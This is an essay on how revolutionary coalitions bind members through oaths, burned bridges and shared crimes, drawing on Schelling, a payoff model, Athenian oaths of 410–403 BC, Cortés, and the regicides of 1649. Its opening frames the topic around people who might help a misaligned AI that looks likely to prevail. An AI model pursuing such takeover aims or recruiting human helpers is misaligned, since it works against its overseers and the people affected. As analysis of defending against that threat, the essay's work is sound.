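# Collective oaths and bridge-burning commitments in revolutionary coalitions, and whether they could bind people against aiding a misaligned AI

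## What holds a coalition together when its opponent looks likely to win

A revolutionary coalition is a group of people who resist a ruler or regime together and expect to suffer together if they fail. The opponent usually has more soldiers and money, and controls the courts and prisons, so members have reason to worry about one another as well as the enemy. They have tried to secure one another's loyalty by swearing oaths in public, signing treasonable documents as a group, and taking part in killings that the other side was unlikely to forgive.

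A coalition that looks likely to lose is hard to hold together, largely because members can get better terms by defecting early. Defection here means leaving the coalition to help or submit to the opponent. Suppose a king's army is advancing on a rebel town. A rebel who submits today may get a pardon, and perhaps an official post. One who submits next month, after half the others have gone, has little left to offer and may hang. So each rebel has a reason to submit early, and suspecting that the others have realized this gives them another. Yet if many submit, the rebellion collapses, even though most of those who left would have preferred it to win.

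The same question arises about people tempted to side with a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. If such a system looked likely to prevail, a person might do better by helping it early, although nearly everyone would lose if many people did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names malice, a belief that less human control would be desirable, and emotional attachment to AI systems as possible motives for removing human control. It describes the prevalence of these motives as very uncertain.

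### Ways of binding a member

A commitment device is a step someone takes now to penalize or rule out one of their own later choices. The mildest one in this history is the mutual oath, a promise that members swear to one another, usually in public and often before a god. Someone who has sworn can still defect, but faces guilt, disgrace, or whatever punishment they expect from the god.

Burning bridges is a harsher method, in which members destroy their own chance of being accepted by the opponent if they defect. For instance, a member might publicly insult the king too badly for him to overlook. The opponent's expected hostility then deters defection, even if the member has no conscience.

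Shared complicity binds members because all of them take part in an act the opponent would punish. This removes everyone's way back at once and gives each member something to hold over the rest. *An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), gives a simple example in which a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner and the prisoner would gladly promise silence, but neither can find a way to make the promise believable. If the prisoner has done something that exposes him to blackmail, he can confess it. If he has not, he might do such a thing in front of his captor, "to create the bond that will ensure his silence".

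None of this steadies the other members unless they hear of it. They need common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, by the economist Roger Myerson (2009), uses a small game to show why expectations about other people matter. Two players choose at the same moment whether to be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly, each gets 50. If both are aggressive, each gets 20. If one is friendly and the other aggressive, the friendly player gets nothing and the aggressive one gets 40. Each does best by matching what they expect the other to do, so mutual friendliness and mutual aggression are both stable. A player does better by being friendly only if they think the chance that the other will be friendly is more than two thirds.

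If "friendly" becomes "stay" and "aggressive" becomes "defect", this game describes the coalition's problem with the opponent left out. Two people can end up in the bad outcome even if neither is a coward or a traitor. Myerson, following Schelling, argues that anything that draws the players' attention to one stable outcome can lead them to expect it and therefore choose it. An oath that people swear in each other's hearing is well suited to drawing their attention to staying. It could work even among atheists, provided each thought the others would take it as the signal to stay.

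### Why giving up an option can help

A person can gain by having fewer choices. Schelling's main example is a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He wants it for $16,000, but the seller knows he would pay more. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling writes that the buyer has altered his own incentive "voluntarily, conspicuously, and irreversibly".

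The last two adverbs matter most for coalitions. If the seller never learns of the bet, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. The seller can also offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Schelling adds that a buyer who bets with many people at once makes this much harder, since the seller would have to bring all of them into the negotiation. That is a good argument for having members swear oaths to one another rather than to a single leader. An opponent can capture or bribe one leader and have him release everyone, but would find it hard to get several hundred members together to release one another.

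An easier way to undo a commitment is to argue about what it means. Schelling observed that if one side can show the other that its commitment is ambiguous, or does not apply to the case at hand, the commitment may lapse without anyone openly breaking it. He advised tying threats to visible acts instead of intentions and leaving little room for judgement. In an oath or pledge, the same advice applies to the trigger clause, which is where a member looking for a way out will look first. This clause specifies which event brings the duties into force and who decides that the event has happened.

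Schelling's idea of bargaining by binding oneself did not come from studying revolutions. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short recollection from 1993, he wrote that it came to him as a graduate student, while he was reading reviews of a famous book on game theory rather than the book itself. *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine 2024) traces his 1956 essay to negotiations over American foreign aid and dates his turn to military strategy to the following years. By the 1960s he was writing about armies. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, discusses "the old business of burning bridges". An enemy who thinks his adversary will run may keep advancing as long as there is a bridge to run across. Once the adversary has burned the bridge, the adversary has to fight even if he would rather run, so the enemy must decide whether he wants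 that fight.

The ancient writers whom theorists like to cite paired this tactic with its opposite, leaving the enemy a way to retreat. Schelling recounts how the Greek commander Xenophon, hoping to deter an attack, placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine but wanted the enemy to see easy retreat in every direction. When he had to storm a hill himself, he left the defenders a way to escape. Machiavelli made both tactics into a rule in the chapter of his *Discourses* titled *A prudent captain will do what he can to make it necessary* (Standard Ebooks text): a captain should make fighting necessary for his own soldiers and unnecessary for the enemy. The second half of the rule threatens any coalition that relies on burned bridges, because a clever opponent will try to make defection attractive again by offering a pardon, amnesty or payment.

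### The ships at Veracruz

The standard example of a bridge-burning commitment is Hernán Cortés, who is popularly remembered for burning his ships on the coast of Mexico in 1519 so that his men would have to conquer or die. The historian Federico Navarrete points out in *Destruir las naves, una decisión estratégica* (2019) that even the Spanish histories do not say he burned them; the image is a later invention. Cortés and his captains holed the ships or ran them aground, used some of the timber for a fort, and kept all the metal fittings, which they could not have replaced. A year and a half later, the Spaniards used the fittings in a small fleet they built for the siege of the Aztec capital. They could equally have used them in ships to sail to Cuba, so destroying the original ships was hard to reverse but quite possible to reverse.

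Cortés's own explanation is more useful here than the legend. Writing to his king in October 1520, Cortés, in *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, reported that friends of Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, had plotted to seize a vessel and carry word to the governor. Other men wanted to leave because the Spaniards were so few and the people of the country so many. He feared that if the ships stayed, his men would mutiny and leave him "almost alone", so he had the ships stranded, on the pretext that they were unseaworthy. The worry was defection from within, and the opponent whom his men might have joined was a fellow Spaniard. It also follows that most of the expedition committed themselves to nothing. Their commander removed an option from them and misled them about why, which is some distance from the house buyer and his bet. (Cortés had every reason to take sole credit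 in a letter to the king. Navarrete thinks it likelier that he acted with the consent of his leading captains.)

The leaders' rebellion against Velázquez, the governor, bound them more strongly than the loss of their ships, and it came first. Velázquez had sent the expedition to explore and trade. By founding their own town and preparing a conquest, the leaders defied him and became rebels whom he could put to death. In the weeks before they disabled the ships, they also tried and executed several of his loyalists. Navarrete argues that their one hope was to win enough land and wealth for the king to forgive them. They had burned their bridges in the full sense, and the only exit left depended on victory, as a leader would want.

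### A small model

A numerical example makes it easier to see how these bonds differ. Let p be the chance that the opponent wins, and score each outcome by how good it is for one member. A member who stays gets 10 if the coalition wins and −20 if it loses. A member who defects gets 4 if the coalition wins, because they live under the better government but have no honour in it, and 2 if the coalition loses, because the opponent leaves defectors in peace.

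If p is the probability that the coalition loses, staying is worth 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p, on average, and defecting is worth 4(1 − p) + 2p, or 4 − 2p. Staying is at least as good as defecting only if p is at most 6/28, or about 0.21. This member would therefore defect if they thought the coalition had a 75% chance of winning, even though they want it to win and would still want that after defecting.

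Each bond changes what a defector can expect:

| What binds the member | Defector's payoff if the coalition wins | Defector's payoff if the opponent wins | Member stays while p is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 | 0.21 |
| A guilty conscience that costs 3 whoever wins | 1 | −1 | 0.32 |
| A penalty of 9 that only a victorious coalition can impose | −5 | 2 | 0.41 |
| An opponent who treats defectors as badly as loyal members | 4 | −20 | any value |
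| The same opponent, after a pardon that the member believes | 4 | 2 | 0.21 |

The numbers are invented, and the order of the second and third limits depends on them. A penalty of 4 instead of 9 would give a limit of 0.31, slightly worse than the conscience's limit. But the way each bond behaves as the coalition's prospects get worse does not depend on the numbers.

A coalition's penalty for defection is weakest when the coalition most needs it, because a member who expects the opponent to win does not expect to face the coalition's judges. At p = 0.9, the penalty would have to be 192 to keep this member from leaving, while guilt would have to be about 19. That is still a lot of guilt, but guilt does not weaken as defeat becomes more likely, and it also deters defections that nobody else would discover. An oath that people sincerely believe in may therefore do more for a losing side than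 a court that can hang traitors. A side that is confident of winning but has few sincere believers should probably prefer the court.

A burned bridge deters defection at any p because it makes a defector's fate under a victorious opponent as bad as everyone else's, though it makes staying no better. The two choices then differ only if the coalition wins, when staying is worth 10 and defecting 4. That difference hardly matters when defeat is nearly certain: at p = 0.95, staying is worth −18.5 and defecting −18.8, so the member stays, but a small inducement could change their mind. A burned bridge also doesn't stop anyone from fleeing to a third country. If exile is worth −5, a member with no bridge back will still flee once p passes 0.5. Cortés's men could still have fled after the charge of rebellion, but stranding the ships prevented them from leaving.

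The pardon in the last row undoes the burned bridge completely, but only if the member believes it. Myerson explains that people make promises like this to influence what someone else does, and once that other person has acted, the promiser may have no reason to keep the promise. A king who has already won gains little by sparing former rebels, unless he expects more rebellions and wants future rebels to trust him. If our member gives the pardon an even chance of being honest, the limit is 0.35, and if they give it one chance in ten, the limit is 0.73. A coalition with burned bridges therefore has an interest in making the opponent look treacherous, and the opponent has an interest in visibly treating the first few defectors well.

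The opponent's chance of winning, p, falls as more members stay, though it has been held fixed so far. Suppose that in a coalition of a hundred, p is 0.1 if everyone stays and rises in equal steps to 0.9 if everyone leaves, ignoring the small effect of any one member's own choice. A member with no bond will stay if they expect at least 86 of the hundred to stay. That threshold drops to 73 for a member with the conscience in the table, 62 for one who faces the penalty, and zero for one with a burned bridge.

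Suppose that 62 of the 100 members have burned their bridges and everyone knows it. That is just enough to hold 11 others who fear the coalition's penalty. Those 73 are enough to hold 13 whose only bond is conscience, and with 86 staying, the last 14 stay too, though nothing binds them. Dutta and Ishii's *Coordinating by Not Committing* (2013) proves a similar result for two players in a game like Myerson's. If each player can discard options beforehand at a small loss of payoff, and can also give up the ability to discard more, then under certain technical restrictions they reach the good outcome, sometimes without either having discarded anything. Their game, however, does not include anyone who offers the players pardons.

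If the pardon is restored and all 62 believe it, the coalition won't necessarily break up immediately, since each of them will still stay if they expect nearly everyone else to. But none of them is now certain to stay. If members come to believe that 15 of them are leaving, the 62 and the 14 who never had a bond all do better to leave too. Without them, neither conscience nor the fear of a penalty is enough to keep the remaining 24.

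## Athens, 415–403 BC: crimes as pledges and an oath against tyranny

Athens fought Sparta on and off from 431 to 404 BC and lost. In 411 and again in 404, small groups of citizens replaced its democracy with an oligarchy. Supporters of oligarchy sometimes secured one another's loyalty by committing crimes together. The democrats' best-known response was an oath in which every citizen swore to kill anyone who overthrew the democracy.

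### Two crimes offered as pledges

One night in 415 BC, a group of men damaged Herms across Athens, stone pillars topped with the head of the god Hermes. Andocides, an associate of theirs, described the plot fifteen years later in his courtroom defence, *On the Mysteries* (translated on Perseus). He said that a man named Euphiletus had proposed the attack as a pledge, or *pistis*, among the group. The Greek word covers both a promise and anything a person gives to prove that he can be trusted. Andocides said that he had argued against the plan and was ill in bed when the others carried it out.

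The conspirators were furious that Andocides was "in the secret without having taken any active part". A man who had smashed a statue could not report the others without incriminating himself, but Andocides had much less to confess. Two of the conspirators visited him the next day and said they would be good friends to him if he kept quiet and enemies if he did not. He replied that they had far less to fear from what he knew than from what they had done.

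The city broke the group by guaranteeing immunity to a man named Teucrus. Andocides reports that Teucrus then named eighteen of those responsible. Some fled abroad, and the city executed the rest. Andocides was later imprisoned with much of his family on the word of a false witness, and he named four more. Those four went into exile, and he claimed to have saved twelve relatives from execution. Once the city offered immunity for information, members could escape punishment by revealing the secret that had bound them together.

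(Andocides was pleading his own case and may have tidied the story. The lists of the accused are probably sound, though. Hansen (2015), in *Is Patrokleides' Decree (Andoc. 1.77–79) a Genuine Document?*, points out that many of the names recur in inscriptions recording the sale of the condemned men's property.)

In 411 another group used a murder in much the same way. The Athenian fleet was then at Samos, an allied island, where three hundred Samians had sworn oaths to one another and were about to attack the island's democrats. They and their Athenian friends, including a general named Charminus, killed Hyperbolus, an exiled Athenian politician. Thucydides says that the Samians gave the Athenians "a pledge of good faith" by doing so (*History of the Peloponnesian War*, translated by Charles Foster Smith, 1919). In Richard Crawley's translation (1914), the plotters kill him with the help of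 Athenians "to whom they had sworn friendship", which would make the pledge an oath and the murder merely something they did together. The Greek, "giving them a *pistis*", fits Smith's version better.

Killing Hyperbolus could bind the plotters without losing them anyone they might need. Thucydides calls him a villain whom the Athenians had banished without ever fearing his power. *Assassinations, Elections and Democracy* (Cartledge, 2026) leaves his death out of a study of Athenian political murders because it was too insignificant. But the Samian democrats learned of the plot, appealed to sympathetic Athenians in the fleet, and fought back, killing thirty of the three hundred plotters. Harris (2015), in *The Authenticity of the Document at Andocides On the Mysteries 95-98*, treats the murder as what provoked them, while Thucydides says only that they had become aware of the design. If Harris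 is right, a murder conspicuous enough to bind the plotters also warned the people they were plotting against.

### What the Athenians swore

In Athens itself the oligarchs took power in 411 as a council of Four Hundred and held it for four months. A broader regime followed, and by 410 the full democracy was back. On the usual dating, the Assembly then passed a decree proposed by Demophantos. A text of the decree survives in Andocides' speech *On the Mysteries*, though someone else may have inserted it there.

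Under the decree, anyone who suppressed the democracy, or who held public office after its suppression, became a public enemy. Anyone could kill him without legal or religious guilt. The city would confiscate his property and give a tenth of it to Athena. All Athenians had to assemble by tribe and by deme (local district) and swear to these terms over an unblemished sacrifice. Shear's *Polis and Revolution* places the ceremony just before the great festival of Dionysus in 409.

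Each man swore to kill, if he could, "by word and by deed and by vote and by my own hand", anyone who overthrew the democracy, held office after its overthrow, tried to become a tyrant or helped to install one. If someone else did the killing, he would regard the killer as pure, sell the dead man's goods and give the killer half the proceeds. If a citizen died in the attempt, the others would treat him and his children as they treated Harmodius and Aristogeiton and their descendants. Those two men had killed the tyrant's brother in 514 BC, and Athens honoured them with bronze statues. Each man also prayed for blessings if he kept the oath and for the destruction of himself and his family if he broke it.

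Each citizen also annulled every oath sworn against the democracy "at Athens or in the army or elsewhere". This made the ceremony a counter-oath, which a victor imposes to cancel earlier promises. A man who had sworn loyalty to an oligarchic club might have feared divine punishment for abandoning it, but the citizens had now publicly declared him free of his oath.

The clause about office-holders is the cleverest part of the decree, because oligarchs need councillors and magistrates, and many people who would never lead a coup would take a post after one. A trial under a restored democracy would hardly worry them if they expected the oligarchs to last, so the decree authorized anyone to kill them at once. But the killer would get his half of the dead man's property, and his orphans their support, only if the democracy came back.

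### Teegarden's argument

In *The Oath of Demophantos, Revolutionary Mobilization, and the Preservation of Athenian Democracy*, the historian David Teegarden (2012) argues that the oath helped to save Athenian democracy. In his account, democrats learned from the coup of 411 how hard it was to rise together and designed the oath to make it easier, which it did when a second oligarchy seized power in 404.

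According to Thucydides, a population used to democracy let the Four Hundred take over because Athenians were afraid of how many conspirators there might be and did not know how many of their fellow citizens still favoured democracy (summarized in Loddo 2014, a review of Teegarden's book *Death to Tyrants!*). Young oligarchs had already murdered Androcles, a leading democrat.

To explain how such a silence ends, Teegarden borrows from the social scientist Timur Kuran. People under a regime often hide their opinion of it, and each has a threshold, the amount of open opposition they need to see before they join in. Suppose nine citizens all detest the oligarchs. The boldest will act once one other person has acted, the next once two have, and so on up to the ninth, who waits for nine. None of them will go first. If an outsider kills an oligarch in the main square, the boldest joins him, then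 the next, until all nine have joined. But if the boldest needs to see two people act, nobody joins after the killing, even though the nine hate the regime just as much.

In Teegarden's account, the killing of Phrynichus, one of the most extreme of the Four Hundred, set off the rising. An assassin killed him, allegedly in the crowded market square, soon after he returned from trying to make peace with Sparta. The regime failed to respond. According to Harris's summary of Thucydides, the murder emboldened Theramenes, a more moderate oligarch, and led soldiers who were building a harbour fort for the Four Hundred to stop work and arrest one of the regime's leaders. The Assembly soon voted the Four Hundred out.

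The oath was meant to make the next Phrynichus easier to kill and the killing more likely to set off wider resistance. Teegarden draws on the political scientist Michael Chwe, who studied how royal tours let subjects see one another supporting the king. Citizens swore the oath in front of their tribe and deme, which made their promise common knowledge. In the example of the nine, suppose the boldest now waits for two others to act before he does. If the oath leads each citizen to wait for one person fewer, a single killing is again enough to set the others moving.

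The oath was tested in 404, when the victorious Spartans oversaw the appointment of thirty men to run Athens. That winter Thrasybulus, who had helped to restore democracy in the fleet in 411, seized the hill fort of Phyle with seventy exiles. His force grew to seven hundred, then about a thousand, and defeated the Thirty in battle the next year. Teegarden's article credits the oath "at least in part". His later book, *Death to Tyrants!*, calls it "largely responsible", in a passage quoted in another review of the book (Gottesman 2014).

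The growth of Thrasybulus's force looks like people joining once enough others had. It would look the same without an oath, because winning skirmishes also attracts recruits. Many citizens also behaved as if they had never sworn. The Thirty filled a council of five hundred, and most of its members had served on the previous council, according to the orator Lysias, whom Harris cites. On the usual dating of the oath, most of these men would have sworn a few years earlier to kill anyone who held office after the democracy was overthrown, as they were now doing.

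Loddo also raises a doubt about the starting point, because scholars disagree over how attached the Athenians were to democracy in 411, and some think that part of the public viewed the proposed changes favorably. Harris suspects that Thucydides exaggerated the intimidation, since Lysias wrote that the oligarchs had "persuaded" the people. If many citizens kept quiet because they were content, a ceremony revealing everyone's views would also have revealed their contentment.

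### Whether the decree came in time

The oath may not even have existed in 404. Harris has no doubt that Athens had a decree of Demophantos, because the fourth-century orators Demosthenes and Lycurgus refer to it. But he considers the text in Andocides a forgery and dates the real decree to 403 or shortly afterwards. If he is right, the oath came too late to rouse anyone against the Thirty.

Much of his case is about wording. The opening does not follow the formulas of other decrees from the same year, and some of the words never appear in Athenian decrees of the period. He also relies on Lycurgus, who had the decree read aloud in court in 331 and said the Athenians had passed it after the Thirty. Anyone could check what Lycurgus said, because the decree stood on a stone at the council house.

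Xenophon also attributes speeches to two opponents of the Thirty, Thrasybulus before the decisive battle and the herald Cleocritus after it. Neither mentions an oath to kill tyrants. Thrasybulus talks about exile and stolen homes, and Cleocritus about shared festivals and the number of dead. Harris admits that nobody knows how closely Xenophon followed what Thrasybulus said. Even so, if the men had all sworn to kill the Thirty, Thrasybulus would have had an obvious reason to mention the oath before leading them into battle.

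Hansen defends the text and the date of 410. His best evidence is the name of the council's secretary. An inscription shows that the first secretary of 410/9 was called Klegenes, a very rare name, and came from a district of the tribe Aiantis. The text in Andocides has a secretary called Kleogenes, with Aiantis presiding. Hansen thinks a copyist changed the rare name to a more common one, and asks how a later forger could have come so close by chance. Harris replies that correcting the name assumes the document is genuine. To explain Lycurgus's version, Hansen suggests that the Thirty destroyed the original stone and that Lycurgus knew a replacement stone with a new heading.

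The secretary's name is hard to explain away, and it makes a date of 410 somewhat more likely than not. Teegarden's thesis therefore remains possible, but no participant is known to have mentioned the oath in 404 or 403.

### Who counts as a tyrant

Even if every Athenian did swear the oath in 409 and meant it, they would still all have had to recognize the same moment to act. Gottesman doubts that a law or ritual could assure an assassin that the public would agree with him about his victim. John Wilkes Booth shouted the Latin motto about tyrants when he shot Abraham Lincoln, but that did not make the public agree that Lincoln was a tyrant.

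Greek history has many such cases. Timoleon of Corinth killed his brother as a would-be tyrant, which divided the city. When the Corinthians later recalled him to public life, someone told him that they would consider him a tyrant's killer if he did well and his brother's killer if he did badly. Harmodius and Aristogeiton, the models in the oath, are also a doubtful case. Cartledge follows Thucydides in holding that their victim was not the tyrant and that they killed him over a personal insult. After Phrynichus was killed, the interim regime jailed one of the men involved, Thrasyboulos of Kalydon, but the restored democracy gave him a gold crown, money and citizenship.

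The two coups in Athens were especially hard to classify. In 411 the Assembly itself voted for the changes that brought in the Four Hundred. In 404 it chose the Thirty, with a Spartan commander advising, and many citizens welcomed their first executions because the victims were hated informers. A man who had sworn to kill anyone holding office "after" the democracy's suppression could honestly have argued for months about whether that had happened yet. The oath set severe penalties but was vague about when they applied, and it left each citizen to decide for himself.

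A later Athenian law against tyranny, carried by Eucrates in 337/6 BC, forbade the Areopagus, a council of former magistrates, to meet if the democracy fell. Teegarden reads this as an alarm. If the councillors stayed at home, everyone would see the empty chamber and know that it was time to resist. The signal would then be a visible event rather than a matter of judgement, much as Schelling advised for threats. But Gray (2017), in a further review of *Death to Tyrants!*, asks how the councillors would have known that the democracy had fallen. Someone still had to decide, and Gray notes that Athenian democrats as prominent as Demosthenes and Aeschines accused each other of wanting to undermine the democracy.

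Gray also worries that such laws could do harm by encouraging suspicion. He recalls Argos in 370 BC, where popular leaders stirred up distrust of prominent citizens, some of whom began to plan a coup. One plotter denounced thirty others under torture. The people clubbed some 1,200 suspects to death, and killed the popular leaders too when they tried to calm things down. Gray does not attribute the killings to a law against tyrants, but a duty to kill traitors on sight would probably have made them worse.

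### How the Thirty tried to spread the guilt

The Thirty also had a loyalty problem. They were few, depended on a Spartan garrison, and were making enemies through their executions. Ancient writers put the total number executed at about 1,500. Theramenes, now one of the Thirty, warned that the regime could not last without more partners. Critias, its most forceful member, and the others responded by enrolling three thousand citizens who were supposed to share in the government, and they disarmed everyone else.

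The Thirty also decided that each of them should seize a foreigner living in Athens, to be killed for his property, saying this was to pay the garrison. Theramenes refused, and Xenophon's *Hellenica* gives the speech in which Critias demanded his death. Critias complained that Theramenes had helped to start the revolution but was looking for a way back to safety now that the rest of them "have manifestly become hateful to the democrats". He argued that a traitor was worse than an enemy because people make peace with enemies. The Thirty had Theramenes put to death.

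The Thirty gave similar orders to people outside their own ranks. They told Socrates and others to arrest Leon of Salamis, whom they wanted dead. Socrates risked his life by going home instead. Others arrested Leon, and the Thirty killed him without a trial. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates says that the Thirty gave many people such orders to involve as many as possible in their crimes. By refusing, he avoided the shared guilt that would have tied him to them.

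The largest attempt of this kind came after Thrasybulus surprised the regime's troops near Phyle and killed more than 120 infantrymen. The Thirty wanted a refuge and chose Eleusis, a town on the coast west of Athens. They told the townsmen to register for a census, then sent each man out through a gate towards the sea, where servants tied him up. The next day they summoned the infantry on the roll of the Three Thousand, and the cavalry, to a concert hall in Athens.

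Critias told them that the government existed for their benefit as much as for his, so they had to share its dangers as well as its honours. He told them to condemn the prisoners, "that you may have the same hopes and fears as we", and showed them where to cast their ballots in full view. Armed Spartans filled half the hall. Xenophon remarks that the proceedings also pleased those citizens who cared only for their own advantage.

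This was a clear case of shared complicity, and its purpose was announced in advance. Because the ballot was open, nobody could later claim to have voted against. But the Spartans were also in plain view, so if the democrats won, a voter could tell them he had been forced, and they might well believe him.

### What happened after the defeat

Soon afterwards Thrasybulus marched by night to Piraeus, the port of Athens, and occupied the hill of Munychia. The Thirty attacked uphill in a column at least fifty shields deep and lost. Critias died along with about seventy others. The victors took the weapons of the dead but left their tunics, and men from the two sides began to talk.

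The herald Cleocritus then made his speech. He reminded the men of the city that they had been schoolmates and fellow soldiers of the men they were fighting, and told them to stop obeying the "most accursed Thirty". He said his own side had mourned some of those killed that day as bitterly as theirs had. He had no power to promise anyone a pardon, but he blamed only the leaders and left room for everyone else to come back. The surviving officials led their troops home, partly because the men were listening to him.

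The next day the Three Thousand quarrelled wherever they were posted. Those who had committed especially violent acts were afraid, and insisted that they must not surrender to the men in Piraeus. Those who were confident they had done no wrong said there was no need to suffer for the Thirty and no reason to obey them. In the end they voted to depose the Thirty and elected ten men in their place.

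So the bond held for men who had good reason to fear the democrats, and they wanted to fight on even with the war going badly and their leader dead. But the vote in the concert hall had not produced enough such men. Xenophon does not say how many of the confident men had voted against the Eleusinians. Since the Thirty had summoned the infantry on the roll, many probably had, and had decided that it did not count. Voting together under guard seems to have bound people much less than violence they had committed individually. In any case, the loyalty of the guilty was of little use once the others could outvote them.

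After the Thirty were deposed, the Ten who replaced them kept fighting, and the survivors of the Thirty withdrew to Eleusis, which they had emptied of its inhabitants to use as a refuge.

### The amnesty of 403

The Spartan king Pausanias brokered a settlement in 403, and the Athenians swore another oath. In the part Andocides quotes, each citizen swore to hold no grievance against any other, "save only the Thirty, the Ten, and the Eleven". The translation's notes identify the Ten as a board that had governed Piraeus and the Eleven as police magistrates who had carried out the Thirty's orders. Even these men could receive amnesty if they submitted to an examination of their conduct in office. Members of the new council swore to allow no prosecutions over past events except against those who had fled to Eleusis.

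The named exceptions covered at most 51 posts, and several of the men who had held them were dead. Everyone else who had served the oligarchy no longer had to worry about which side won. The oath formalized a division that had already appeared among the Three Thousand, and its terms were more generous than many of them had a right to expect, since it also protected men who had committed violence. The oligarchs at Eleusis held out until 401.

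The democrats had strong motives for revenge, so the men they had forgiven needed a reason to trust their promise. Shear thinks Athens recovered so quickly partly because Sparta might have intervened to enforce the agreement. Neither side could ignore this outside power, which made the promise easier to trust.

The amnesty left some victims' families without legal recourse. The sons of Leon of Salamis could not prosecute Meletus, who had arrested their father and did not deny it. Epichares, one of Andocides's accusers, had sat on the council under the Thirty. Andocides told the jury that the old law against holding office after the fall of democracy would have allowed anyone to kill Epichares on the spot.

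This also complicates the oath of Demophantos. If Hansen is right, the Athenians put the decree back up after 403, and if Harris is right, they first passed it at about that time. Either way, they were threatening future collaborators with death while forgiving past ones. A man deciding whether to take office under a later oligarchy could read the threat on the stone and also remember what had happened to Epichares. The Athenians never learned which would have influenced him more, because nothing seriously threatened their democracy again until the Macedonian conquest of 322.

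Andocides was relying on the amnesty himself. He admitted to the jurors that this defence was dangerous, because accepting it would also clear his accusers. The jury acquitted him.

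## Signing treason together: England in 1649 and America in 1776

The pledges made in Athens left little written evidence, so Andocides could tell a jury that he had been ill in bed while his friends smashed the Herms, and no document disproved it. The men who condemned Charles I to death in 1649 and the delegates who declared American independence in 1776 signed their names on parchment. A signature is hard to deny later, and the other signers can see it at once. Whether it also keeps a signer from returning to the king's side depends on whether the king sees it and how much he is willing to forgive.

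### The covenants of 1638 and 1643

By the time Parliament put Charles I on trial, much of England had sworn to defend him. That oath grew out of an earlier one in Scotland, where Charles was also king. His attempt to impose an English-style service book on the Scots led to riots in Edinburgh, and he demanded that his council there punish the organisers. In February 1638 his opponents responded with the National Covenant, which Scots of every rank signed. The National Library of Scotland's *Signing of National Covenant* credits the Edinburgh lawyer Archibald Johnston of Wariston with helping to draft it, and describes swearing it as a religious experience for many. *The Scottish National Covenant* renewed a confession of faith that Charles's father had signed in 1580, which made it awkward for the king to condemn.

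Five years later Parliament was at war with Charles and wanted Scottish help. Parliament and the Scots agreed on *The Solemn League and Covenant*, which members of the House of Commons took in September 1643. Each man swore for himself, with his hands raised to God, to reform the church and to defend everyone else who took the oath. He promised not to let anyone persuade or frighten him into "defection to the contrary part" or a "detestable indifferency or neutrality", and to report any threat to the cause that he could not stop himself.

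In February 1644 Parliament extended the oath to all men over eighteen. *An Ordinance, enjoyning the taking of the late Solemn League and Covenant* set out the ceremony. The minister read the whole text from the pulpit while the congregation listened bareheaded. The men then stood, raised their bare right hands, and signed or marked a roll that the parish kept. A man who refused got a second chance the following Sunday. If he refused again, or stayed away from church, his name went to the House of Commons.

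Every man could therefore see that his neighbours had sworn, but he learned much less about whether they meant it, because refusing was risky. The Presbyterian Reformed Church raises a similar difficulty about the Scottish covenant. A mass oath gets its moral force from people taking it voluntarily, but later acts made the covenant compulsory.

The covenant of 1643 also had a badly ambiguous clause. People who swore the covenant promised to protect the king and his powers "in the preservation and defence of the true religion" and of his subjects' liberties. A royalist could read this as a duty to defend the king whatever he did, while a supporter of Parliament could read the second half as a condition, so that the duty lapsed if the king attacked true religion.

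The Scots were the first to split over what they owed Charles I. In December 1647 a group of nobles promised him military help, and in return he agreed to authorise the Solemn League and Covenant and to establish a presbyterian church for three years. *The Engagement, the Universities and the Fracturing of the Covenanter Movement, 1647–51* describes a split so bitter that Robert Baillie, a leading Covenanter, fell under suspicion after he refused to vote for removing a minister who had merely failed to oppose the deal.

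### Fifty-nine names on a death warrant

After Parliament's army won the war, its allies in the Commons set up a court to try Charles I and appointed 135 men as judges. Barclay (2024), in *Richard Ingoldsby*, reports that at least 57 of them met in the Painted Chamber at Westminster on 29 January 1649 and signed and sealed his death warrant. In the end 59 signed, fewer than half of those appointed. Charles was beheaded on 30 January.

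Nobody knows how freely the 59 signed. The few accounts of the meeting come mostly from people who had reason to excuse themselves or blame others. At a trial in 1660, a witness swore that Oliver Cromwell, the army's most powerful commander, and Henry Marten, a fellow judge, had marked each other's faces with ink. Barclay thinks such horseplay would have been in character for both men, but the witness was testifying against Marten, and the restored monarchy benefited if the king's killers looked frivolous.

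Richard Ingoldsby, a cousin of Cromwell's, said in 1660 that Cromwell had physically forced his hand across the parchment and then attached his seal for him. Barclay finds it possible that Cromwell put pressure on him, especially as Ingoldsby had probably not attended the trial. But Ingoldsby's signature on the surviving warrant looks normal, which would be surprising if Cromwell had been moving his hand.

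The signers of Charles I's death warrant may never have thought of it as a way to bind one another, but it gave the king's son a list of their names. Their side governed England for most of the next eleven years, so they had little reason to abandon it. Their commitment was tested after Cromwell died in 1658 and his son Richard lost power the following year.

### The pardon of 1660

Ingoldsby was one of the few who could still change sides. Barclay argues that Ingoldsby had been loyal to the Cromwells rather than to the republic, and once Richard had fallen he was soon in touch with royalist agents. Early in 1660 he backed George Monck, the general whose army made the monarchy's return possible. When another general, John Lambert, escaped from the Tower of London and tried to raise troops for the republic, Ingoldsby pursued and captured him.

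The exiled Charles II still promised Ingoldsby nothing. In a declaration from Breda in the Netherlands, Charles had offered a wide pardon but left the fate of the regicides, the men responsible for his father's death, to Parliament. In May the Commons let six of its members appointed as judges in 1649 speak in their own defence, and Ingoldsby told them the story about his hand. His colleagues were happy to accept it. He received a royal pardon, sat in four more Parliaments and became a gentleman of the king's privy chamber. Barclay suggests he could tell such an unlikely story because he knew how much his capture of Lambert was worth.

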